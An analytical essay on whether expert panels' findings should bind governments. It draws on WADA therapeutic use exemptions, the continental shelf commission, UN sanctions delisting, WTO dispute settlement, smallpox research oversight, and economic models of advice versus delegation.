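Some ordinary medicines can also improve an athlete's performance. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which governments and sports organisations run jointly, prohibits many of them but lets athletes who are ill apply for a therapeutic use exemption. The current rules took effect in January 2023, and the Dutch government's gazette, Officiële Bekendmakingen, published the full text. An athlete must show that each of four conditions is more likely than not to hold:

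- The athlete needs the substance to treat a diagnosed medical condition, and clinical evidence supports this.
- The treatment will not improve performance beyond the athlete's normal state of health.
- The treatment is an accepted one for the condition, and no reasonable permitted alternative exists.
- The need does not result from the athlete's own earlier use of a prohibited substance without an exemption.

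A cyclist with type 1 diabetes who needs insulin should meet these conditions easily, but a middle-aged runner who wants testosterone would find it harder. The physicians would have to work out how healthy he would be without his condition and make sure that the dose only restored him to that level. If his testosterone was low because he had once taken steroids, they would have to refuse, however ill he was.

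The physicians are not allowed to consider anything else, including whether the medicine is the safest choice, whether it is legal in every country, or whether the athlete might win.

Each national anti-doping agency and international sports federation sets up its own committee, which should include at least three physicians who have experience treating athletes. Members must declare conflicts of interest. Athletes who compete internationally apply to their federation, and others apply to their national agency. The committee usually decides within 21 days of receiving a complete application.

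WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code 2021* (2021) sets the rules for review. If a federation refuses to recognise a national agency's exemption, the athlete or the agency can refer the matter to WADA, which must review it. WADA must also review an exemption granted by a federation if the athlete's national agency objects, and it may take up any other case. WADA's own committee of physicians applies the same four conditions, and WADA reverses decisions that do not meet them and lets the rest stand. Athletes can appeal further to the Court of Arbitration for Sport or, below international level, to a national appeal body.

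Under the Code, a failure to decide within a reasonable time counts as a refusal, so the athlete can appeal. WHO had no such remedy when the Commission on Narcotic Drugs left its cannabis recommendations unanswered for 22 months.

Governments do help to set the rules. The 2023 standard is an annex to a 2005 anti-doping treaty and took effect for every party to it. Through WADA, governments also share control of the list of prohibited substances. WADA can ban a substance that meets two of three tests: it may enhance performance, it may endanger health, or its use violates the "spirit of sport". Pharmacologists have no special authority on the spirit of sport. An athlete cannot challenge the list, even by arguing that a banned substance has no effect, and neither can the physicians who grant exemptions.

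Administrators can set aside the four medical conditions only when an athlete has already taken a substance and refusing an exemption would be "manifestly unfair". For athletes at national or international level, WADA must approve the exemption. It may give or withhold approval at its absolute discretion, and nobody can appeal its decision.

WADA's Executive Committee approved a new version of the *International Standard for Therapeutic Use Exemptions* (2025) in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the standard, physicians must assess the four medical conditions, while anti-doping organisations decide whether an athlete had a good enough reason for applying late. No exemption may last more than ten years. The physicians should seek consensus but can decide by majority, so a split like the one that left the mpox committee without agreed advice would not prevent a valid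 decision.

New Zealand's rules, in the Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 13*, give arbitrators a smaller role in appeals against WADA's own decisions, where they can consider only whether WADA acted arbitrarily. If WADA reversed an athlete's exemption, the athlete could not win merely by persuading the arbitrators that WADA's physicians had weighed the evidence badly.

Around 1 to 3 per cent of athletes need an exemption, according to the International Testing Agency (ITA, 2026), which runs anti-doping programmes for many federations. The ITA handled about 650 applications in 2023 and 850 in 2025, and attributes the increase to more federations using its services. China's national agency, CHINADA (2026), received 160 applications in 2025 and granted 53. Russia's agency processed 204 that year, up from 78 in 2022, according to Athletics Illustrated (2026). By June 2026 Russian athletes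 had submitted another 101 applications, of which 79 had succeeded.

Applications can go unapproved without a physician refusing them, so these figures do not show that Chinese physicians are stricter than Russian ones. In triathlon, according to Slowtwitch's *Privacy Matters*, athletes made 78 applications to the ITA's partner federations between 2019 and 2025. Physicians approved 28 and refused one. In the other 49 cases, the athlete had withdrawn the application, had turned out not to need an exemption, or was still waiting for an answer.

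Outsiders cannot check whether physicians applied the conditions properly in a particular case, because the files are confidential. The ITA publishes anonymous totals but does not break them down by country, since the numbers are small enough to identify individuals. In March 2026 the triathlete Sam Laidlow campaigned for anti-doping bodies to publish every exemption. Slowtwitch, a triathlon magazine, replied that athletes deserve medical privacy. As a compromise, other anti-doping bodies currently check the decisions on the public's behalf.

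Another complaint is that athletes use genuine exemptions to gain an advantage. Cycling Weekly's *TUEs don't help you win an Olympic medal, according to anti-doping study* reports that the British cyclist Bradley Wiggins and his team, Team Sky, faced accusations of "crossing an ethical line" in their use of the system between 2011 and 2013. They denied wrongdoing. Two WADA officials, Alan Vernec and David Healy, later examined the five Olympic Games from 2010 to 2018. According to Eurosport, athletes had exemptions in 0.9 per cent of competition entries, and those with exemptions won 21 medals. They were 1.13 times as likely to win a medal as other competitors, which Vernec described as "no meaningful association".

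The study is reassuring but inconclusive. With only 21 medals, chance could easily account for a ratio of 1.13, and a rough calculation puts the plausible range at about 0.7 to 1.7, which is consistent with either no advantage or a large one. WADA was also assessing its own system. The study does suggest that exemptions are too rare to explain many Olympic results.

The conditions can also be hard on athletes. The American triathlete Jocelyn McCauley asked for an exemption for fertility treatment and did not get one. The four conditions concern only illness, treatment and performance, so an athlete's wish for a child does not count by itself. A political body could have made an exception out of sympathy, but it could also have made one for a national champion with a weaker case.

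### Limits that become final on expert advice

Under the law of the sea convention, a coastal country has rights to the oil, gas and minerals of the seabed up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, and further if its continental shelf, the submerged edge of the continent, extends further. The convention sets limits through formulas that scientists can apply. One lets a country claim the seabed up to 60 nautical miles beyond the foot of the continental slope. Another lets it claim seabed further out where the sediment is at least as thick as 1 per cent of the distance to the foot of the slope. At 100 nautical miles (about 185 kilometres) from the foot of the slope, the sediment must be at least 1.85 kilometres thick.

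Countries send their survey data to the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf, whose 21 members are scientists elected by the convention's member states. This commission is separate from the one that assesses plans for deep-seabed mining. Under the UN's *Annex II. Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf*, it considers the data and makes recommendations, and it can give countries technical advice while they prepare their claims.

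Only the coastal country can set the limits, and the commission's recommendations are not themselves binding. But under Article 76(8) of the convention, limits that a country sets "on the basis of" those recommendations are final and binding, as the UN notes in a paper on the commission's work. On the usual view, other members of the convention must respect these limits. The country cannot later extend them if new surveys suggest that it could have claimed more.

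A country that disagrees can send a revised or new submission, which the commission then assesses. The convention sets no maximum number of rounds and appoints no third body to break a deadlock. No one can force the country to accept a limit, but its claim is not final until it does.

A country may also set limits without the commission's agreement. In 2012 the commission made recommendations on Japan's claims in the western Pacific, including the seabed near Oki-no-Tori Shima, two small, barren rocks. In 2014 the Japanese cabinet declared limits to the west and north of the rocks, and the northern part of the area was broader than the commission had specified. The convention does not define how closely a country must follow the recommendations for its limits to be set "on the basis of" them, so it is unclear whether Japan's were. Allowing any departure would make the experts' findings little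 more than advice, while allowing none would leave the country no discretion, even though it is responsible for setting the limits under the convention.

A court might have to answer that question, but it is unclear how the question would reach one. The convention provides for both the commission and a general system of courts and tribunals, but does not explain how they relate. Legal scholars have written at length about this gap, including Noyes in *Judicial and Arbitral Proceedings and the Outer Limits of the Continental Shelf* and Oude Elferink in *The Continental Shelf beyond 200 Nautical Miles*.

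*Submissions to the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf* (2026) explains that the commission declines to interpret the convention where an issue goes beyond science. For example, a geologist can measure the sediment around a rock, but whether an uninhabitable rock gives its owner any rights to the continental shelf is a question of law. Staying out of such disputes protects the commission's reputation for neutrality but leaves some claims unresolved.

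The commission's power therefore depends on how much a country values certainty about ownership. An oil company is unlikely to drill where ownership is in doubt, so a government that hopes to license drilling has good reason to accept the commission's line. A government that mainly wants to assert a claim has much less reason to accept it.

### Recommendations that stand unless governments unite against them

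The UN Security Council keeps a list of people and organisations linked to al-Qaida and Islamic State. All countries must freeze the assets of those on the list and deny them arms, and listed people may not travel abroad. In 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who examines requests to come off the list. The Ombudsperson asks whether the available information gives a reasonable and credible basis for keeping the name on the list. According to the UN (2024), the work includes consulting governments, doing independent research, and interviewing applicants and their lawyers.

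The Ombudsperson reports to a committee made up of all 15 members of the Security Council. At first the committee could remove a name from the sanctions list only if every member agreed. Since 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all its members agree to keep them. If they do not all agree, any member can still have the question sent to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. A permanent member can therefore block a removal, but it has to do so openly in the Council.

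In its 26th report on the Ombudsperson's work, the UN counted 100 requests that had gone through the whole process. The committee granted 70 and refused 30, which took 65 people and 28 organisations off the list. The totals do not include what the Ombudsperson recommended in each case, so they cannot be used to work out how many recommendations, if any, governments blocked. In June 2025 the committee removed another entry after considering the Ombudsperson's report, according to a UN press release in Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025).

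The WTO has a similar rule for trade disputes. A panel, usually of three people, decides whether a government has broken WTO rules. The panelists are experts in trade law and policy, not scientists. WTO members adopt the panel's report unless they all agree to reject it or one of the parties appeals. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) restates this rule, which is called negative or reverse consensus. Rejection is almost impossible because the government that won the case would have to agree to it, so the absence of rejections is little evidence of whether the losers accept the panels' reasoning.

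Governments can still delay a report if both sides agree. A panel reported in July 2026 on a Chinese complaint about Turkish measures on electric vehicles. In November the two countries asked for more time to seek a settlement, and the other members agreed to wait until 17 December, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Such a delay does the expert finding little harm. The report gives each side a clear idea of what will happen if the talks fail, which may help them settle.

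The two rules give governments different ways to contest a finding. A single member of the sanctions committee can take a disputed recommendation to a political body, but a government that loses before a WTO panel can appeal only to another group of experts. That made the WTO's findings formally stronger, but it also gave unhappy governments a reason to attack the appeals court.

### Smallpox: experts approve projects, governments decide on the stocks

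Smallpox has been eradicated, and WHO allows only two laboratories to keep the live virus: one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and the other at VECTOR, a Russian institute near Novosibirsk. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member governments vote, has repeatedly postponed destroying these stocks and has allowed limited research in the meantime.

The Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research, a group of scientists, oversees that research. WHO convened it in 1999 to carry out an Assembly resolution, and its members come from all of WHO's regions, according to WHO's page on the committee. It also oversees safety inspections of the two laboratories and the distribution of the virus's DNA to other scientists.

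In a presentation on its own work, the CDC said that the committee votes every year on all projects that use live virus. The considerations it listed for proposals were compelling results with related viruses, a need for the smallpox virus itself, and requests from drug regulators. The CDC had eight approved projects at the time.

Formally, the committee's role is still advisory. WHO says it oversees the research programme itself, with recommendations from the committee. In an older case, the committee recommended letting the two laboratories insert a fluorescent marker gene into the virus to help them test drugs, and letting laboratories elsewhere work with fragments of up to 20 per cent of its genome. According to Miller's *7 recommendations on smallpox*, some researchers objected to parts of the package, and WHO had yet to approve any of it. A project therefore needs the committee's approval,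 but that approval is not always the final step.

The World Health Assembly decides whether to keep live variola virus for research. In 2024 it endorsed keeping the stocks, with a review in 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

This division gives each decision to the body better suited to make it. Delegates from nearly 200 countries are poorly placed to judge whether an experiment needs live smallpox virus or could use a related virus, and a committee of virologists has no special standing to decide whether the world should keep running the risk of an escape. Because the two decisions are separate, a government that wants the stocks destroyed does not have to oppose every experiment, and approval of an experiment does not commit the Assembly to keeping the virus after the next review.

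The separation is incomplete, though, because the committee also advises on the stocks. Its members agreed by consensus that the laboratories should keep them for research on smallpox and mpox. Virologists who study smallpox may well value further study more than other people do. Each approved project also gives governments another reason to delay destroying the stocks. According to WHO, all the live-virus proposals approved for 2013 and 2014 were extensions of existing work, which suggests that projects can run longer than the committee first allowed.

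By 2019 the committee had concluded that nobody needed live virus to develop safer smallpox vaccines, beyond the studies it had already approved. This is some evidence that it does not simply look for reasons to keep the virus. The People's Health Movement (PHM), a campaign network that wants the stocks destroyed, cites the finding to support its case. The finding narrowed the scientific case for keeping the virus, but the decision remained with governments in the Assembly, which kept it for other purposes, such as work on treatments and diagnostic tests.

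### How governments resist findings they cannot override

The WTO's Appellate Body was designed as a standing court of seven judges to hear appeals from panels. Its rulings took effect under reverse consensus, so a losing government could not block them. But members appoint the judges by ordinary consensus, so one government still has the power to keep a seat empty.

The United States has blocked every appointment to the WTO's Appellate Body since 2017, according to RFD-TV's *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*. An appeal needs three judges, and the terms of two of the last three ended in December 2019. The EU has argued that since 11 December 2019 the WTO has no longer guaranteed a binding decision with a right of appeal, and it repeated this position in EEAS's *EU statements made at the regular Dispute Settlement Body meeting* (2026). On 24 November 2026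 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the seats. The United States again refused, according to the WTO.

The American government argues that the judges broke the WTO's agreements by creating rights and obligations that members had never accepted, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Whatever the merits of each example, the WTO system has a real weakness. Governments need a way to correct a binding court that misreads a treaty, but at the WTO a correction would usually need the consent of the members that benefited from the mistake. The American response took the right to a binding appeal from every member, including those that had no complaint about the judges.

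Reverse consensus still applies to panel reports, but any losing government can now avoid it by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. The report has no binding force while the appeal is pending. In February 2026 the United States appealed a ruling against tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act. According to *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026), it also blocked the 95th proposal to appoint judges that same week.

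Some WTO members have partly replaced the Appellate Body with the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which lets participants appeal to arbitrators, but only in disputes with one another. WTO members are also discussing whether to make panel reports final, which would close the loophole by ending the right of appeal. Governments that feared mistakes by the Appellate Body might be no happier with panels whose mistakes couldn't be corrected on appeal.

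Under the law of the sea convention, the country that nominated a member of the seabed commission pays that member's expenses on commission business. A government that wanted to slow the commission could cut its nominee's funding, and a poor country may be unable to support a nominee at all. Members also depend financially on governments that may have claims of their own. This does not prove that members favour their sponsors, but paying their expenses from a common budget would remove the suspicion.

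Governments can change the criteria that experts apply when they dislike the findings, as the ozone parties did over economic feasibility in 2004. In sport, taking a medicine off the prohibited list would make exemptions for it unnecessary, and a stricter condition for exemptions would reduce the number that physicians could grant. Both would be legitimate uses of political authority if the new rule applied to everyone. Governments could still time a change to help or hurt one applicant, but a ban on applying new criteria to pending cases would largely prevent this.

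A legally binding finding may still need a government's cooperation to have any effect. Japan could declare a wider continental shelf than the commission had recommended because Japan makes that declaration itself. The American and Russian governments hold the live smallpox virus. WHO inspects their laboratories, but if either government began a project that the committee had refused, WHO could do little more than expose and condemn it. Sport has a more dependable sanction, because an athlete who uses a prohibited medicine without a valid exemption can fail a drug test and be banned from competing.

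Sport's exemption system is also harder to disable by blocking appointments than the WTO's Appellate Body was. Many separate agencies and federations choose their own committees, and none needs the consent of all the others, so if a government blocked one committee, the rest would keep working. The drawback is that committees can judge similar cases differently, which WADA's power to review decisions is meant to correct. The Appellate Body ruled more consistently because it was a single court, but for the same reason one government could stop it by blocking appointments. The WTO's founders could have reduced this risk by letting judges stay in office until they were replaced, or by allowing a large majority to appoint judges when consensus failed.

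## The argument for binding findings and the objections to it

Governments can frustrate even a binding finding, as the United States did by leaving the WTO's appeals court without judges. Whether findings ought to bind in the first place is a separate question. The argument that they should, at least in decisions on exemptions, has four premises:

1. Whether a request meets the criteria depends on facts, such as whether a substitute works.
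2. Experts judge those facts better than government delegates do.
3. Delegates have interests, such as protecting an industry at home, that pull them away from the criteria.
4. Making the findings binding removes that pull without creating a worse one.

If all four are true, governments would apply their own criteria more faithfully by letting the experts' findings decide. A diabetic cyclist's request for insulin nearly satisfies all four. Greenland's request for a larger whale quota fails the first, because the IWC had to judge how much whale meat people needed as well as how many whales hunters could safely take.

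### Facts and values in the criteria

Words such as "feasible" and "safe" combine facts with a judgement about how much cost or danger is acceptable. The experts on methyl bromide and the American government disagreed partly because nobody had decided whether a "feasible" alternative was one that growers could afford or one they would choose themselves. Drafters can remove some of this ambiguity by setting a threshold, for instance by counting an alternative as feasible if it raises a grower's costs by less than a fifth. Setting the threshold is a political choice for governments, but economists can then apply it.

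Uncertainty is harder to remove by definition. The philosopher Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), pointed out that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists who accept one have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had asked themselves the question in that form.

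Suppose a panel of toxicologists estimates a 3 per cent chance that a pesticide will contaminate a village's well. The toxicologists can defend that estimate, but they have no special authority to decide whether a 3 per cent chance is "safe". If a treaty binds governments to a finding of safety, it also binds them to the panel's tolerance for risk.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, proposed that scientists assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave others to act on them. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. The same probability that the batch is clean could justify injecting pet monkeys but not children, and the laboratory results don't show which use is intended. Applied to exemptions, Jeffrey's proposal would have the panel report a probability, such as 3 per cent, and governments would set in the treaty, in advance,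 the probability at which a request fails. The finding could then bind without giving the experts any say over acceptable risk.

Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 3 per cent has still accepted a hypothesis, that the probability is 3 per cent. The philosopher Heather Douglas used studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, to argue that the consequences of error also matter earlier, when scientists choose their methods, classify their data and interpret the results. Pathologists, for example, must decide whether a doubtful tissue sample shows a tumour. Counting doubtful samples as tumours makes them more likely to overstate the danger and less likely to miss it. Many such choices have already shaped the data from which a panel calculates a percentage.

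These objections show that no finding is free of values, but values affect some findings much more than others. Two careful panels with different attitudes to risk might report figures of 2 and 4 per cent, but if asked whether the pesticide is safe, they might give opposite answers. Panels can also disclose their choices. UNEP says the methyl bromide committee's standard presumptions must be transparent, justified and clearly stated in its reports. *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning* recommends abandoning the ideal of value-free science and protecting the integrity of expert reasoning by a different standard. In Douglas's work, that standard lets values influence how much evidence is enough but never replace evidence.

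A more practical difficulty is that experts sometimes cannot give a probability. Jeffrey acknowledged that many statisticians thought no number was justifiable in such cases. One alternative is the minimax rule, which is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey called this the counsel of extreme pessimism, and it would usually mean refusing requests for dangerous activities. A treaty that binds governments to probabilities therefore also needs a rule for requests where the panel cannot give one.

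The first premise holds in a narrower form. Governments can reasonably bind themselves to a panel's measurement, its probability estimate, or its verdict on a criterion they defined in advance. If they bound themselves to a finding that something is "safe" without defining the word, the panel would be making a political decision.

### Expert error and conflicts of interest

Expert panels make mistakes. TEAP overestimated how much methyl bromide American growers would need, and the Stockholm Convention's review committee accepted the airline industry's mistaken assurance about UV-328. But the second premise requires only that experts do better than delegates, who probably would not have inspected the aircraft either.

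Experts are not better judges of every factual question, though. The methyl bromide committee knew more about fumigants than about growers' willingness to change, and WHO's drug committee has no special knowledge of cocaine smuggling. A binding rule should cover only the subjects that governments chose the panel's members to assess.

Mistakes also do more damage when a finding is binding, because nobody outside the panel can correct them. The Stockholm parties could add an exemption for aircraft as soon as they agreed that the committee had relied on a false statement. If the committee's recommendation had been binding, the airlines would have had to wait for it to reopen the case. Any binding system therefore needs a quick way to present new facts, and preferably a second group of experts to hear appeals, as sport has.

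Conflicts of interest raise a different problem. Under rules that UNEP described during the 2004 review of the methyl bromide committee, members could not take part in any discussion of a nomination if they had a financial or professional interest in it or had helped to prepare it. The people who know most about fumigating strawberry fields often earn their living from strawberry growers, so a panel that excludes all of them may be impartial but poorly informed.

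Binding findings make this trade-off harder. A company that persuades a binding panel gets its exemption without also having to persuade governments, as it would after an advisory finding. It therefore has more to gain from influencing the experts, and the precautions must be stronger. Publishing the panel's reasons helps because outsiders can then check whether evidence supports a surprising conclusion. This safeguard is limited in sport, where medical privacy keeps the reasons for individual exemptions secret.

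### Whose interests count

The third premise treats delegates' interests as a distortion, but many people would call them representation. A government that defends its growers is doing what voters expect, and voters can remove it, unlike a toxicologist, if they dislike the result. The European judges in the Pfizer case relied on this difference in accountability when they refused to make scientific opinions binding.

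The objection is strong when the people who bear the consequences can vote for the government that decides, but with most international bans they cannot. Methyl bromide released in Florida damages the ozone layer above everyone, yet the American delegation answers only to Americans, and the ones who follow its decisions most closely are the growers who want the gas. Accountability to voters at home is therefore part of the pressure that the third premise describes. Governments also exercised democratic authority when they agreed to the ban and its criteria, and a panel carries out that decision when it applies the criteria faithfully. A government that ignores the criteria to help an applicant departs from what was agreed.

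Domestic law may still limit the effect of a binding finding. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, an environmental group argued that American regulations on methyl bromide were inconsistent with decisions of the parties to the Montreal Protocol. In August 2006 a federal appeals court held that those decisions were not law the agency had to obey. It added that treating them as law would raise serious constitutional questions about delegating lawmaking to an international body. That passage attracted much of the legal commentary, as Opinio Juris reported in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006).

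Governments had at least voted for the decisions in that case. A finding by a panel of scientists would have an even weaker claim to the force of law, unless the treaty and national legislation clearly gave it that force in advance. The court raised the constitutional questions in passing but did not settle them, so it is uncertain whether such legislation would survive a challenge.

This difficulty is much smaller for refusals. A binding refusal keeps in force a ban that legislatures accepted when they joined the treaty, so it gives nobody a new duty. But a binding approval lifts a ban that governments agreed to, possibly against the wishes of people who will bear the risk.

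### Countries that stay out, and fights over appointments

Countries that dislike a treaty's procedures can refuse to join or can leave. Suppose governments override an advisory panel and exempt two harmful activities a year. A binding rule would prevent both, but it would also lead one country to stay out of the treaty and carry out ten harmful activities a year without any ban. The net result would be eight more harmful activities a year. This risk is serious when only a few countries can carry out the dangerous activity, because losing one of them might defeat the treaty's purpose.

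Some governments, however, might find a binding rule more attractive. Countries that objected to cuts in their methyl bromide requests did better than the European Community, which accepted the cuts to its own requests. If governments are willing to accept discipline but fear that their rivals will escape it, a rule that binds everyone gives them a reason to join. Governments have agreed to findings that only unanimous opposition could stop, both at the WTO and in the sanctions committee. It is hard to tell which effect is stronger, because no one has offered the same countries both a binding and an advisory version of the same treaty.

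Binding findings may also shift the political argument to the panel itself, because governments that cannot override a finding have more reason to fight over who sits on the panel, who pays its members and what criteria they apply. At the WTO, the fight over appointing judges undid much of what the binding rule had achieved.

Supporters of binding findings can answer that some of these fights are preferable. An argument about who is qualified to sit on a panel happens before anyone knows which requests will arrive, so governments have less reason to favour a particular applicant. That answer works only if no single government can leave the panel without members. This makes the fourth premise the least secure. Binding findings remove one kind of pressure, but whether they create a worse kind depends on the rules for appointments, funding and withdrawal.

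### A model of advice and delegation

Economists have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which one decision-maker depends on one better-informed expert whose preferences differ slightly from its own. The decision-maker can ask the expert for advice or let the expert decide, and economists call the second option delegation.

Suppose a government must decide how much of a banned pesticide to allow a grower, from 0 to 100 tonnes. Amounts are expressed as fractions of 100 tonnes, so 40 tonnes is 0.4. An expert knows the right amount, *θ*, while the government knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The government's loss is the square of the difference between the amount it allows and *θ*, so an error of 20 tonnes is four times as bad as one of 10. The expert wants the grower to have a little more, *θ* + *b*, where *b* is the expert's bias.

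If the government delegates the decision, the expert always chooses *θ* + *b*, and the loss is *b*².

Advice is more complicated because the government knows the expert has a reason to exaggerate. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that the expert then reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. With a bias of 0.1, the most informative advice has two ranges, below and above 0.3. The government responds with the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. An expert who knows the truth is exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, halfway between those two amounts, and so has no reason to prefer either message. Any finer division would tempt the expert to name a higher range than the true one.

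The average loss from the best possible advice is

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3,

where *N* is the number of ranges. It is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1, a condition that Jain and Roy (2026) derive in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*. When *b* is 0.1, two ranges give 0.4, which is below 1, but three give 1.2, so *N* is 2. The loss is 1/48 + 0.01, or about 0.031, compared with 0.010 under delegation. In tonnes, the typical error is about 18 with advice and 10 with delegation.

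When *b* is 0.3, two ranges already give 1.2, so *N* is 1 and the government learns nothing from the advice. It allows 50 tonnes whatever the expert recommends, and its average loss is 1/12, or 0.083. This is slightly better than delegating the decision, which would give an average loss of 0.090.

In this model, delegation is better than advice whenever advice conveys any information, because with two or more ranges the second part of the formula is at least *b*² and the first part adds to it. Delegation stops being worthwhile once *b* exceeds about 0.29. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, concluded more generally that a decision-maker should delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's own uncertainty. Even when a government is not corrupt, distrusting its expert loses information, which usually harms the decision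 more than the expert's bias would.

Jain and Roy also consider a third option, in which the decision-maker commits in advance to a cap and lets the expert choose freely below it. This often does better than either of the other two. With a bias of 0.3, the best cap is 70 tonnes. The cap stops the expert from being too generous when the right amount is already high.

| Expert's bias | Best possible advice | Delegation | Delegation below the best cap |
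|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

All of these losses are measured against the government's own preferences. The third premise of the argument for binding findings is that those preferences differ from what the criteria require, and adding this to the model changes the result. Suppose the criteria require *θ*, the expert leans 0.2 above it and the government leans 0.1 below it. They are 0.3 apart, so advice again conveys nothing, and the government always allows 0.4. Measured against the criteria, the loss is 0.083 + 0.01, or 0.093, compared with only 0.04 under delegation. But measured against the government's own preferences, the loss is still 0.090 under delegation and 0.083 if it keeps control, so it would refuse to delegate. This example illustrates the difficulty about consent, since a government can rationally reject a rule that serves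 a treaty's purposes well.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, the expert can only send a message that the government cannot check, but real panels publish trial results, calculations and citations that other scientists can examine. The more a government can verify, the less information it loses through distrust, and the weaker this case for binding findings becomes. Advice can also do worse than the formula indicates, because the formula describes the best outcome. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) describes the danger that an expert who expects to be ignored makes no effort, and the government, expecting no effort, ignores the advice. Delegation avoids this danger, which neither side can escape alone when the expert only advises.

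Panels and governments also deal with each other year after year. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) examines a repeated version of the same model, in which the expert can report truthfully in exchange for a compromise. In the outcomes it studies, the decision-maker moves towards the expert's preference by at most half the bias. With a bias of 0.1, the loss would be at most 0.0025, a quarter of the loss from delegation. This result depends on both sides caring a good deal about future dealings. A committee that reviews requests every year might care that much, but a government with one very valuable request might not.

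The expert in the basic model already knows the truth. In a preliminary paper, *A Numerical Analysis of Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission*, Argenziano, Squintani and Severinov (2011) instead made the expert pay for each test. Advice then outperformed delegation when the expert's bias was low, partly because the government could threaten to ignore an expert who had done too few tests. Delegation was best only in a fairly narrow middle range of bias. An expert panel that has to justify its findings to sceptical governments may therefore investigate more thoroughly than one whose findings are binding.

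Several experts can be better than one, especially if their biases differ. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes a minister who receives a junior official's reports only through a senior official with the opposite bias. The senior official filters the reports, and for some levels of disagreement this makes advice better than delegation. Published dissents, like those of the four members of the methyl bromide committee, could similarly give governments more information than a single agreed figure.

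An exemption also does not usually depend on one government. Dozens of governments vote, each with its own interests, and they may trade support on one request for support on another. The model leaves out these bargains, which are among the main reasons to fear overrides. This omission makes the model understate the case for binding findings, whereas most of its other omissions make it overstate the case.

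The effect of making a finding binding also depends on the kind of decision. A government choosing a tonnage can adjust the expert's figure up or down, but many exemptions are simply granted or refused. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, found that in such yes-or-no decisions, advice and delegation lead to the same result if the decision-maker has no information of its own and the expert's bias is small, because the decision-maker follows the recommendation anyway. Under those conditions, making the finding binding would change the outcome only where a government has other reasons to depart from it.

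### Approvals and refusals

For a dangerous activity, wrongful approvals are worse than wrongful refusals, but in the argument so far they have counted as equally bad. Suppose that granting an exemption for a harmful activity causes a loss of 100 and refusing one for a harmless activity causes a loss of 1. A panel has refused a request, and a government is deciding whether to override the refusal.

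If *p* is the chance that the activity would do harm, the expected loss is 100*p* from granting the request and 1 − *p* from refusing it. Overriding the refusal is better only if 100*p* is smaller than 1 − *p*, so *p* must be below 1 in 101. Garfagnini and colleagues use a rule of the same form, in which a project is accepted only if the odds that it is good exceed the loss from a bad project divided by the gain from a good one.

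Governments could rarely be that sure after a competent panel had refused. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are for harmful activities, and the panel refuses 90 of those and 90 of the 900 harmless ones. A refused request is then as likely to be harmful as harmless. To justify an override, the government would need evidence at least 100 times as likely to turn up if the activity were harmless as if it were harmful.

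The result is different for approvals, even with the same 100-to-1 ratio of losses. The panel has approved 810 harmless activities and 10 harmful ones, and the 10 mistakes produce a loss of 1,000. The 90 wrongful refusals bring the total to 1,090, which is more than the loss of 900 from refusing every request. If governments could veto approvals, and they stopped half of the harmful activities and wrongly stopped a tenth of the harmless ones, the total would fall to 671 and allowing exemptions would become worthwhile.

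| Cost of a wrongful grant, if a wrongful refusal costs 1 | Override a refusal only if the chance of harm is below | Total cost with the panel alone | Total cost with a government veto on approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 101 (1 per cent) | 1,090 | 671 |
| 10 | 1 in 11 (9 per cent) | 190 | 221 |
| 2 | 1 in 3 (33 per cent) | 110 | 181 |

At a ratio of 100, therefore, the experts' refusals should be binding and their approvals should remain open to veto. American rules on medical research already work this way. Under eCFR's *Review by institution*, officials of a research institution may reject a study that its ethics board has approved, but may not approve one that the board has not approved. The rules for deep-seabed mining do roughly the opposite, making it hard to overturn the experts' approvals but not their refusals.

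The case for binding findings is weaker when a wrongful grant does 10 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. With the same panel and governments, a veto would then stop too many harmless activities to be worthwhile. It becomes worthwhile only when the ratio exceeds about 16. Binding refusals still make sense at a ratio of 10 unless governments choose their overrides very well. If nine out of ten overrides concerned harmless activities, ten overrides would avoid nine wrongful refusals but allow one wrongful grant, which does as much harm as ten wrongful refusals. At a ratio of 2, that grant would do only as much harm as two, so governments with useful information of their own should be free to overrule a refusal.

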